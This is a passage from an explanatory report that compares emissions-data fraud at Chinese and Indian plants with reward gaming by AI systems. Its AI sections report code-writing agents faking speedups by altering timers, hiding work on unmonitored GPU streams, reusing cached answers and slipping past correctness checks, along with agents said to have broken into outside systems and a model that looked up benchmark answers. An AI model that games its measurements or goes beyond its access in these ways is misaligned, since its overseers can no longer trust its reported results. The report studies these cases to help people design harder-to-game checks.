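| Most polluted | 50 | −40% | None detected |

The satellite figure should fall by less than the stack figure, because other sources in the circle did not have to cut their emissions. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70 percent of local capacity, the two figures fell almost equally in the less polluted regions. In the regions with the strictest limit, where the monitors recorded the largest improvement, the satellite data showed no improvement.

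The researchers suggest that plants there may have falsified readings or left some out. Monitors in these regions sometimes stopped providing data, for 19 days on average, while companies said their pollution controls were out of order. Reported compliance was much better afterwards. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

But plants may have shifted work to dirtier boilers that had no monitors, which would be leakage rather than tampering. The strict regions supplied only about a fifth of the observations in the comparison, and the satellite estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a real fall of roughly 17 percent. Widespread falsification also seems unlikely because only about half of the hourly readings in the strict regions met the new limit after the deadline. Plants that falsified their readings would presumably have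 reported values within the limit. Karplus and colleagues think manipulation was "far from universal".

Satellite measurements and reported emissions can also disagree without tampering. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* compared them at European plants and found several where reported SO2 fell clearly while the satellite showed no trend. The paper gives other sources of the gas and the time of day when the satellite passed over as possible explanations. The Chinese evidence is stronger than a mismatch at one plant because the same method gave reasonable agreement where the limit was easier to meet.

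The comparison can also clear the people who report the data. *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals* (de Foy, Lu and Streets, 2016) found that satellite trends over 18 pollution hotspots agreed well with China's official NOx inventories.

### Fake coal samples in the carbon market

This method works best for gases that disappear quickly, so that whatever is above a plant is mostly recent. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, which makes one plant's contribution harder to pick out. China's national carbon market, which opened in July 2021 for the power sector, relied on a calculation from fuel instead. Ignoring the little carbon that stays in the ash,

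emissions = tonnes of coal × heat per tonne × carbon per unit of heat × 3.664

where the last number converts carbon to carbon dioxide. The heat and carbon figures come from laboratory tests on samples of the plant's coal.

Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* dates the first reports of falsified data in this market to July 2021. China's environment ministry then investigated, and in March 2022 published findings on four firms that had tested coal, prepared emissions reports or verified them. S&P Global (2022) describes the allegations in detail.

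The consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou knew that some clients had not kept their monthly coal samples from 2019 and 2020, and advised them to prepare fake ones. It also forged test reports, and promised in its contracts to turn a client's shortage of allowances into a profit. The testing institute Liaoning Dongmei issued monthly reports with false dates for companies that had handed in their samples in batches.

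The other two firms were supposed to detect such tampering. At SinoCarbon, the people who signed the verification reports had not done the checking. Staff of Qingdao Xinuo "mainly walked around and took pictures" on site visits, and the firm reported checking original test records that did not exist. SinoCarbon blamed Covid quarantine rules and said companies had deceived it with false documents. The other three firms did not respond to S&P Global's queries.

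### What a default value does to the incentive

A plant with no valid coal test still has to report its emissions, so accounting rules usually supply a default value for the coal's carbon content. If the default were the average for all coal, plants with carbon-rich coal would skip the test and use it, and reported emissions would be too low. A regulator can prevent this by setting the default near the top of the plausible range, so that nearly every plant gains by testing.

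Suppose a plant burns a million tonnes of coal a year, and each tonne provides 20 gigajoules of heat and contains 0.028 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule. An honest test would put the plant's emissions at 2.05 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. With a hypothetical default of 0.034, the plant would have to report 2.49 million. Allowances cost about 98 yuan in August 2026, according to 第一财经 (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, so the test saves the plant 43 million yuan, or more than $6 million.

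A plant that has thrown away its samples can save the same 43 million yuan by convincingly forging a test. Raising the default increases the reward for testing and for forging a test by the same amount. A plant that tests its coal can save nearly 11 million yuan more by reporting 0.0265 instead of 0.028, whatever the default is.

The maximum fine for false reporting was 30,000 yuan when the ministry published its findings, according to Sustainable Investor. Even at half the 2026 allowance price, the forgery would have saved this plant about 700 times that amount.

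### New rules and prosecutions

From April 2022, power companies had to file their monthly fuel and production records online within 40 days of the end of each month. Each carbon test report also had to include the same sample's heat value, hydrogen, sulphur and moisture, so that officials could check that the results were consistent. 生态环境部's *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022) explains these changes and also lists limits on verifiers, who may not sell emissions advice to the companies they check or share managers with them.

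China made falsifying carbon data a crime in August 2023, when its highest court and prosecutors' office issued a new interpretation of the criminal law. Caixin Global (2023) reports that people who test or verify emissions can receive up to ten years in prison if they knowingly supply false documents. Regulations to prevent falsification followed in May 2024, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China unveils regulation on carbon emissions trading*.

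The latest revision, in force since 15 August 2026, is mostly about other offences. China Daily's *Strict penalties show country’s commitment to emissions cuts* (2026) describes fines of 1 million to 5 million yuan for companies that fail to surrender enough allowances on time. Managers can now be fined personally, up to 50,000 yuan, if their company obstructs an inspection.

The Chongqing convictions were for supplying false certification documents, the kind of offence that the 2023 interpretation applies to carbon data. But they concerned ordinary pollution tests, so they are only indirect evidence of how the law works in the carbon market. The threat of prison has not stopped laboratories from falsifying pollution tests. The impossible gas samples in Anhui, for example, date from December 2025.

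### Fuel records and stack meters

An emissions figure calculated from fuel can go wrong in the weighing of the coal, the choice of sample, the laboratory test or the arithmetic. A metered figure is the concentration of a gas multiplied by its flow up the chimney, so it can go wrong at the probe, in calibration, in the logger's settings or while the meter is switched off.

Carbon dioxide emissions can be calculated from the carbon in the coal, because nearly all of it ends up as that gas. SO2 has to be measured in the stack, because a plant's scrubber removes some of the sulphur before it reaches the air, and how much it removes depends on how well it is running.

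An auditor can check a fuel calculation long afterwards if the plant has kept its coal samples and invoices. Chinese companies must keep the original records for at least five years. A stack meter's reading can't be rechecked this way because the gas is gone, so the auditor needs another measurement made at the same time, such as the satellite's. But a meter produces thousands of hourly readings a year, enough to reveal suspicious patterns like the improvement after weeks of missing data. Monthly coal tests produce only twelve results a year, and whoever picks the coal can influence all of them.

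### Whether conservation of mass helps

The carbon that enters a boiler has to come out again, so coal purchases, electricity output and emissions should be consistent with one another. Anyone who falsifies one of these numbers may have to falsify others to match. Similarly, in the measurement-tampering experiments, anyone who emptied the diamond vault had to fool three checks that should have agreed.

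Conservation applies to the carbon itself, but an auditor sees only records. The auditor can use conservation to check the plant only if some of those records come from people with no reason to help it. An auditor can check the quantity of coal this way because suppliers keep invoices and grid companies meter electricity. Suppose the plant in the example turns 40 percent of its coal's heat into electricity. If it hid a fifth of the coal, its records would imply an efficiency of 50 percent, which is higher than coal plants achieve.

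Carbon content is less well protected. If a plant reports 0.0265 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule when the true figure is 0.030, its reported emissions fall by 12 percent, while its coal purchases, heat and electricity stay the same. The plant has to falsify only the coal test, where the 2022 cases were concentrated.

The extra laboratory results required since 2022 narrow this gap. 司, 宋 and 司 (2026), in *不同煤种单位热值碳含量差异及其在煤电企业掺配降碳中的应用研究*, tested the coal at a power company in Henan and found that carbon content rises almost linearly with heat value, so a forger who lowers one but not the other may be caught. But average carbon per unit of heat differed by 14 percent between the lowest and highest types of coal, so a false result within that range could pass as coming from a different coal unless somebody checked what the plant had bought.

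A fake sample is harder still to detect, because it is real coal and its test results will all agree with one another. In 2025 Chongqing arranged for a public laboratory to retest coal from power plants twice a year (重庆市生态环境局, *关于开展2025年全国碳市场重点排放单位煤质分析比对工作的通知*, 2025). Companies could ask the laboratory's staff to help take the sample on site, or could post one themselves. Retesting a posted sample would expose a laboratory that had invented the original results, but not a plant that sent the wrong coal.

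Finally, reviewers have to act when the numbers disagree. An auditor in Russia approved reports that a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it had generated, even though this plainly violated conservation of mass. Chongqing's reviewers were stricter. According to 重庆市生态环境局's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*, they found 286 problems in the monthly filings of 32 power companies in 2024 and sent filings back 203 times, mainly because supporting documents were missing or did not support the figures. The notice does not say whether any of this was fraud.

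Cross-checks have exposed fraud mostly through contradictions simpler than a discrepancy in the carbon balance. Some of Zhongtan Nengtou's projects had several sets of production and coal reports with different values. The Anhui laboratory's workers had supposedly been in four places within a minute, which is impossible, and the Chongqing laboratory's records did not match its workers' movements. The satellite study came closest to checking a physical balance, but it cast suspicion on a group of plants without identifying an offender.

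A carbon dioxide meter in the stack would give coal plants a check they lack, because emissions calculated from a false coal test would not match the meter's reading. A plant could still defeat the check by falsifying the test and the reading by the same amount, which would be much easier if the same contractor tested the coal and ran the meter.

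## AI systems scored on physical and machine-measured quantities

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people to judge its attempts. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and chooses the better one. A model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward. The raters saw the scene from a single camera angle, and the agent learned to place the hand in front of the object so that it appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, includes this example.

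The hand example supports the argument for grounded rewards, since a sensor that detected contact with the object would not have depended on the camera angle. But measurements can miss things too. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a set of designs and keeps the best-scoring ones, to make an oscillator on a real circuit board. An oscillator produces a steady electrical wave. Designs scored higher for a strong, steady output with a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second. They had deliberately removed the capacitors that an engineer would normally use to set the frequency.

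The algorithm found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Each score came from a 2-millisecond sample, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal stayed steady for that long. The instrument measured the output accurately, but a circuit could score well whether it generated the wave or picked it up.

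In another of the 26 cases, an agent changed what its reward program detected. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) rewarded an agent for reaching the Oracle, a character several floors down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, all without leaving the first floor. It ate a yellow mould that makes the player hallucinate, which causes every monster on the screen to keep changing its appearance. It then waited until a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. The mould worked like the tomato-watering agent's bucket, except that nobody had put it there as a trap. Earlier agents had not found the trick, perhaps because they explored the game less thoroughly.

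Dharna and colleagues also describe an experiment that is relevant to Silver and Sutton's plan for agents with world models. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned simulation of the video game Doom, and it learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters' fireballs from forming. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that a strategy like this fails in the real game because it steers the simulation into situations that it predicts badly. A climate agent that planned with a world model could exploit the model's errors in the same way.

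### Timing computer code

Elapsed time is a physical quantity, and computers measure it accurately. AI systems that earn reward for speeding up code are therefore the closest existing test of whether physical objectives resist gaming. Most of the evidence concerns kernels, small programs that run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. A researcher gives the system a working program, usually written with a standard library called PyTorch, and asks for a faster kernel that produces the same output. The score is

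speedup = time taken by the original ÷ time taken by the new kernel

A separate check compares the two outputs on some test inputs, and a kernel that fails it scores nothing.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make code 10 to 100 times faster. (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs.) Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

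*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also from Sakana, reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the most widely used test of kernel writing. When the researchers left out the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. The researchers built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures time in several ways. On this benchmark, their system still produced some kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as the originals.

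*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU programs, with speedup as the reward. A GPU can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time, but the benchmark's timer measured only the main one. Of 250 programs the model wrote, 82 ran work on extra streams, which made the average speedup appear to be 18-fold. For example, if a job takes 6 milliseconds and the program moves 5 of them to a second stream (invented figures), the timer records 1 millisecond, and the program seems six times as fast although the job finishes no sooner. The developers changed the timer so that it waits for every stream to finish.

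### What failed in 589 rejected programs

The largest breakdown of gaming by type comes from NVIDIA. For *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write kernels for 235 tasks taken from real AI models. The researchers rejected 589 submissions (14.5 percent) for gaming. The table lists the four most common methods.

| What the program did | Share of all submissions | What failed |
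|---|---|---|
| Calculated less precisely than the task required | 6.4% | The accuracy check was too loose |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 3.3% | The program could alter the clock |
| Ran work on a stream that the timer did not watch | 2.5% | The timing left out part of the work |
| Saved the answer during the correctness check and reused it when timed | 1.6% | The timed runs repeated the same inputs |

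Only the second method is measurement tampering, and it accounts for fewer than a quarter of the rejected submissions. Most of the other programs exploited what the clock did not cover, without altering it. Using the unwatched stream resembles leakage, because the work still happens but outside the measurement boundary. In a rarer method, which closely resembled a defeat device, the program did the full calculation until it had passed a correctness check, then skipped the calculation in later runs.

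Lin and colleagues responded with a fix for each method. They tightened the accuracy limits, confirmed before and after each run that the timing functions were unaltered, and gave the program fresh inputs every time. They also banned extra streams, although some legitimate programs use them. An AI model checks every submission for subtler tricks, and a person reviews any kernel that might become the new standard for a task.

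The reward for speed also produced real improvements. The researchers calculated the shortest time the hardware could take to do each task, then measured how many times longer each program took. For the kernels that passed the checks, the median ratio was lower than for the original programs by a factor of 2.0 to 3.4, depending on the task category.

More recent benchmarks separate the timer further from the program it measures. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer as a separate process that the kernel cannot reach, and times the kernel inside the full AI software that would use it. Work on a hidden stream then either adds to the measured time or produces a wrong answer. The safeguards in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) include inspecting code before it runs and rejecting any that alters the timing functions.

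### Physical limits and AI judges

No honest kernel can finish faster than the chip can do the arithmetic or move the data, so

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses this limit to look for cheating, flagging any kernel that runs in less than 90 percent of the minimum time. An auditor would make the same kind of check by flagging a coal plant that reported an impossible efficiency.

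The check seldom caught anything, because most cheating kernels were not fast enough to break the limit. Suppose the minimum is 50 microseconds and a good honest kernel takes 120. A kernel that skips one step of the calculation might take 80, which is a large gain and still physically possible. (These figures are invented.)

The researchers therefore also had an AI model read the code and decide whether each kernel did the intended work. A third check removed kernels that only called the standard library, which broke the test's rules but was not necessarily dishonest. In one set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average speedup was 5.34 before this filtering and 2.85 after, and gaming accounted for most of the difference.

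Some of these decisions could be hard even for a careful reader. In one KernelBench task, the original program finds the largest number in each row, then subtracts the average of what is left. Only one number is left per row, so it equals the average and the result is always zero. AI models often used this fact to write a kernel that filled the output with zeros. The answer is correct and the speedup is real, and the researchers concede that one could call it a valid optimisation. They dropped the task because it no longer tested what they wanted.

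Although the reward in these cases was a physical quantity, measured time, developers still needed a judge to decide whether a program had done the work. AI judges can be fooled too. Dharna and colleagues describe a system by Pourcel and colleagues (2024) in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model added comments that listed impressive skills, and the second copied those skills into its labels even when the puzzle was trivial. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller. The AI reviewers of kernels face a similar risk if they read a program's comments along with its code.

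### Instructions, training and capability

Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models often gamed its research-engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication, reports that the task they gamed most was making a training script run faster. According to METR figures reprinted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the model gamed the task in 80 percent of attempts with the original instructions, 70 percent when told not to reward hack, and 95 percent when asked to use methods the task's designer likely intended. All the rates are multiples of 5 percent, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and the differences could be chance.

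*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* tested two warnings on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, in four setups. One warned against gaming in general, and the other against relying only on the standard library. Library-only kernels became rarer in all four setups, falling from 345 to 51 in one. Gaming became rarer in two setups and more common in the other two. A ban on one specific act may be easier for a model to follow than a general ban on gaming, though the researchers repeated each setup only once.

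Training can make gaming more common if the model cannot produce honest solutions. *Kevin* (2025) reports that small models often copied the original program instead of writing a kernel. When a model cannot write a working kernel, its copies are likely to be the only attempts that earn reward, so training strengthens copying. The developers switched to a more capable model, which still sometimes left the hard part of the program untouched. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used the standard library's functions. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes more elaborate gaming, such as a program that ran the original code and then passed the result through a custom kernel that changed nothing.

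More optimisation can also mean more gaming. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* let agents improve code against one set of tests, then scored the results on tasks the agents could not see. According to *SpecBench* (2026), which reprints the study's abstract as an earlier version of the work, 73.8 percent of KernelBench optimisations improved the visible score without improving performance on the hidden tasks. The overall share of such cases rose from 26.4 percent after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8 percent after 100. This definition of gaming is broad, since it includes ordinary overfitting to the visible tests.

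Results are mixed on whether more capable models game more. The study of warnings found more gaming by stronger models. GPT-5.2 often wrote kernels that returned a stored answer, which weaker models seldom managed. Rogero cites two other studies with a similar pattern, each with an exception for one family of models. Rogero also notes that *SpecBench* found less gaming by more capable models.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. Its agents repeatedly rewrote their own supporting software, and the researchers tested successive versions on 38 combinations of kernel and training context that had not been used to select them. Later versions gamed the run-time tasks less often, though the researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

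### Robots, reactors and cooling systems

Agents have also succeeded at controlling real equipment. Dharna and colleagues cite reinforcement learning systems that optimised data centres and controlled the plasma in a fusion reactor, and present these as achievements rather than cases of gaming. These projects show that a measured objective can produce useful results outside a computer. They don't show how often such projects succeed, because a list of achievements leaves out failed attempts.

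Controllers of this kind may also have few opportunities to cheat. A cooling agent that can only adjust fans, pumps and temperature settings cannot edit the electricity meter. It could still save energy by letting the servers run too hot. An engineer verifying the savings would therefore have to record server temperatures as well as meter readings, and would also need a baseline that allowed for the weather.

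A language model that writes and runs code has far more freedom, because it can often read or change files in its environment, including those that time and score its work. The high rates of gaming in kernel writing may therefore be due as much to this access as to the quantity that developers measured.

### Agents that investigate their tests

According to Rogero, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other organisations in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. METR investigated the incident and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in how their work would be scored.

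Some models can also recognise a particular test. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark and searched the internet for the answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, was designed to recognise a test and behave well during it.

### Counting cases and comparing rewards

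Collections of anecdotes cannot show how common gaming is, because people remember and report the experiments that surprised them, and nobody counts the ones in which the agent did the task as intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection, contains stories that researchers sent in response to requests on mailing lists. Dharna and colleagues gathered theirs from researchers' own accounts, interviews and publications.

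The kernel studies do report totals, but they count different things. *CUDA-L1* gives the share of programs that used one particular loophole, NVIDIA's figure is the share of submissions that its checks caught, and *SpecBench* reports how often an improvement failed to carry over to hidden tasks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 automatically scored tasks and found that leading models could game 323 of them, or 16 percent. This figure measures how many tasks have a loophole, which a model working normally might not use. Most of these figures leave out gaming that no check detects.

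None of these studies shows whether agents game grounded rewards less often than judged ones, which is the main question. The 2017 study of human preferences came fairly close. In eight simulated robotics tasks, researchers trained some agents on the measured reward and others on human comparisons. Agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the measured reward. But the researchers scored both groups by that same reward, so an agent that gamed the measurement would have counted as a success.

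A proper comparison would need a third measure, hidden from the model. For example, researchers could run the same model on the same kernel tasks 200 times, with 100 runs chosen at random to be rewarded on speed measured by a clock and the other 100 on an expert's estimate of speed from reading the code. They would then test every kernel on new inputs inside a complete application, and count a run as gamed if its reward had risen but its real performance had not. If 30 of the clock runs and 45 of the expert runs were gamed (invented figures), the difference of 15 percentage points would be about twice its standard error of 7, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the clock is gamed less often.

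Both groups would also need the same number of optimisation steps, because gaming can increase as optimisation continues. That is difficult because a clock can score thousands of programs in the time an expert takes to read a few. Developers who choose a clock will probably use it for much more training, so a second comparison should give each group the same budget instead. The clock might lead to less gaming in the first comparison and more in the second.

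## Features of measurement regimes that reduced manipulation

Pollution regulators have taken part in controlled experiments that compared ways to protect measurements from manipulation by the people being scored, and some of these protections worked. The experiments did not compare measurement with human judgement. AI researchers still lack experiments of this kind for grounded rewards.

The results are easy to misread because reported and real pollution can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a factory emits 150 units but reports 100. After an honest auditor arrives, the factory cuts its emissions to 120, which the auditor reports correctly. Real pollution has fallen by a fifth, but reported pollution has risen by a fifth, so a regulator who looked only at the reports would think the reform had failed.

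### Auditors that factories did not choose

Since 1996, a court order in Gujarat, India, has required annual environmental audits from factories with a high potential to pollute. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gas. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the measurements at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

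The researchers and the state regulator tested a different system in a trial of 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

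Even a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit is a threat to an auditor who falsifies results often. If the checks are independent, an auditor who falsifies the results of ten visits has only an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of avoiding a repeat visit every time.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For particulate matter, these auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit. They had reported 73 percent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

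Under the new system, assigned auditors filed about 80 percent fewer false reports of compliance across all pollutants, but some false reporting remained. Assigned auditors still placed 39 percent of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at factories they had been assigned to than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

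Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no repeat visits can simply keep the extra money. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the readings. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

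Some separate evidence supports paying auditors by accuracy. Reported pollution at factories with assigned auditors had been declining during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay scheme began. But everyone in that group moved to the scheme at the same time, so something else could have contributed to the jump.

### Whether the factories became cleaner

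About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings.

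The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. These factories were also the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. More honest reports therefore reduced pollution mainly at factories that the regulator was likely to punish.

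The new system left some ways to cheat. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls just for that day. About 30 percent of factories in each group submitted no audit in an average year. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken after two years if the people who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Verifiers under Joint Implementation

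Under Joint Implementation, projects chose and paid the firms that verified their emission cuts, the same arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* quotes the Stockholm Environment Institute's finding that verifiers often missed obvious mistakes and questionable claims. Where only the host government supervised verifiers, "any non-performance had no consequences."

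*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* concluded that about three-quarters of the programme's credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Their use may have allowed global emissions to be about 600 million tonnes higher than otherwise.

Verifiers' incentives were only one of the programme's problems. Several host governments had more national allowances than they needed, so they lost little by approving bad projects. None of the projects had randomly assigned verifiers, so it is impossible to say how much better such verifiers would have done.

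Repeat inspections by a second inspector could probably have caught a plant that reported burning more waste gas than it had generated. They would have been much less help in checking additionality, which depends on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. An inspector can repeat a meter reading but cannot measure that baseline.

### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

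Automation reduces the number of people who handle a reading, which should leave fewer opportunities to change it. When China's central government suspected that local officials were tampering with air-quality data, it introduced monitors that reported automatically.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) compares air pollution readings before and after the dates on which cities automated their monitors. Automating a monitor does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden, lasting jump in the readings on that date suggests that the earlier readings were too low. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher.

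According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimated change was positive in more than 70 percent of cities and statistically significant in 33 of them. Under-reporting therefore seems to have been widespread.

Tampering explains the pattern of the jump better than a difference between instruments does, though new equipment might also read higher than old equipment, which would account for some of the jump. The working-paper version of *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* reports that poorer cities had under-reported more, as had cities whose air was dirtier to begin with. A difference between instruments could explain the link with pollution but is a poor explanation for the link with income.

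The 35 percent increase was in recorded pollution, not actual pollution. People responded to the better information by searching online more often for face masks and air filters. That may have protected some of them, but it doesn't show that pollution fell.

Automation also leaves the instrument itself exposed. The station in Xi'an where officials interfered with the sampler was an automatic one.

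### Charging for missing data

An automatic monitor can also stop recording when it suits the plant. Some Chinese coal plants had gaps in their monitoring data of 19 days on average while their pollution controls were supposedly out of order. If a regulator ignores such gaps, or fills them with the plant's usual emissions, a plant gains by switching off its monitor when its emissions are high.

Suppose a plant emits 100 kilograms a day for 20 days and 300 kilograms a day for the next ten, when it turns off the monitor. It has emitted 5,000 kilograms. If the regulator fills the gap with the average of the recorded days, the official total is 3,000. If the regulator instead assumes 400 kilograms for every missing day, the total is 6,000, and the plant would have done better to leave the monitor on. (These figures are invented.)

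The United States' Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995 and capped sulphur dioxide from power stations, included a rule for filling gaps in monitoring records. A short gap in an otherwise complete record penalised an operator little, because the rule filled it with an average of nearby readings. As a monitor's record became less complete, the rule substituted higher values, up to the most that the plant could possibly emit.

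Sulphur dioxide emissions fell under the programme, but this does not show how much the missing-data rule contributed. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) describe American and European pollution markets as a great success. They also note that plants in a market usually differ greatly from those outside it, so researchers have to make strong assumptions to estimate what would have happened without the market.

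### The particulate market in Surat

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues could avoid those assumptions because they helped design a market as an experiment. It covered particulate matter from large coal-burning factories, mostly textile plants, in and around Surat, Gujarat. The state regulator required 318 plants to install continuous monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 of them to the market, while the other 156 stayed under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particulates in chimney gas and relied on occasional inspections.

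The regulator capped the total that plants in the market could emit and issued permits for each kilogram. It gave out 80 percent free and auctioned the rest. At the end of each period of four to six weeks, a plant had to hold enough permits to cover its emissions. The fine for each kilogram without a permit was 200 rupees, while permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees. Plants had to deposit money in advance, so the regulator could collect a fine without first going to court.

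In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456 and failed to post its deposit. The regulator ordered it to close and let it reopen two weeks later, after it posted the deposit and paid a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

Plants held enough permits in 99 percent of cases. The share falls to 97 percent without the extra permits the regulator granted after a Covid lockdown, when the missing-data rule had assigned high emissions to closed plants. Before the market began, only 66 percent of the same plants had met the old concentration limit.

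Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market reduced particulate emissions by 20 to 30 percent compared with plants under the old rules. The lower figure leaves out months in which a plant supplied no data, and the higher one uses estimates for those months. The regulator replaced missing readings with increasingly high values, which gave plants in the market a reason to keep their monitors running. These plants supplied data more often than the others throughout the experiment, although the others had largely caught up by the end.

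In an earlier randomised trial, installing the monitors alone had no effect on emissions. Under the old rules, the regulator could use the readings to decide where to send inspectors but could not fine a plant because of them. The monitors began to make a difference once plants had to pay for each recorded kilogram.

The estimate of 20 to 30 percent comes from the same monitors that determined how many permits each plant had to buy, a weakness the auditor experiment avoided. Plants in the market therefore had more reason than the others to make their monitors read low, and any such tampering would make the fall in emissions look larger than it was. Independent samples from the chimneys would be better evidence of the real fall.

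### Why the market needed no project baseline

Plants in the Surat market paid for what they emitted, so nobody had to estimate what they would have emitted without the market. Because the regulator chose which plants took part, owners could not volunteer in order to be paid for a decline they already expected, as forest owners in California could.

The regulator still had to decide how many free permits to give each plant. It based this on the capacity of the plant's boilers and heaters, which it had calculated before the market began. A plant could not get more permits by polluting more, so it had no reason to inflate its emissions the way an agent might waste energy to raise its own forecast.

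Setting the cap also required judgement. The regulator initially allowed 280 tonnes a month, assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and at the maximum legal concentration. Once the monitors showed that this was too generous, it lowered the cap in steps to 170. A cap set too high would not have rewarded plants for reductions that never happened, but it would not have reduced pollution much.

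The researchers needed a counterfactual to find out whether the market had worked, although the market could run without one. They used the 156 plants under the old rules as the comparison. Those plants' emissions did not affect anyone's payments, so nobody in the market could profit by manipulating them.

A cap is still open to leakage, for example if textile buyers move their orders from Surat to factories in another city.

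*India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, a SciDev.Net news report, says that Gujarat is introducing a second market in Ahmedabad and that the neighbouring state of Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide. Karthik Ganesan of the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, a research institute in New Delhi, told the site that such markets need investment and extensive staff training and may take years to make a noticeable difference in India.

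### Working out emissions from clean air

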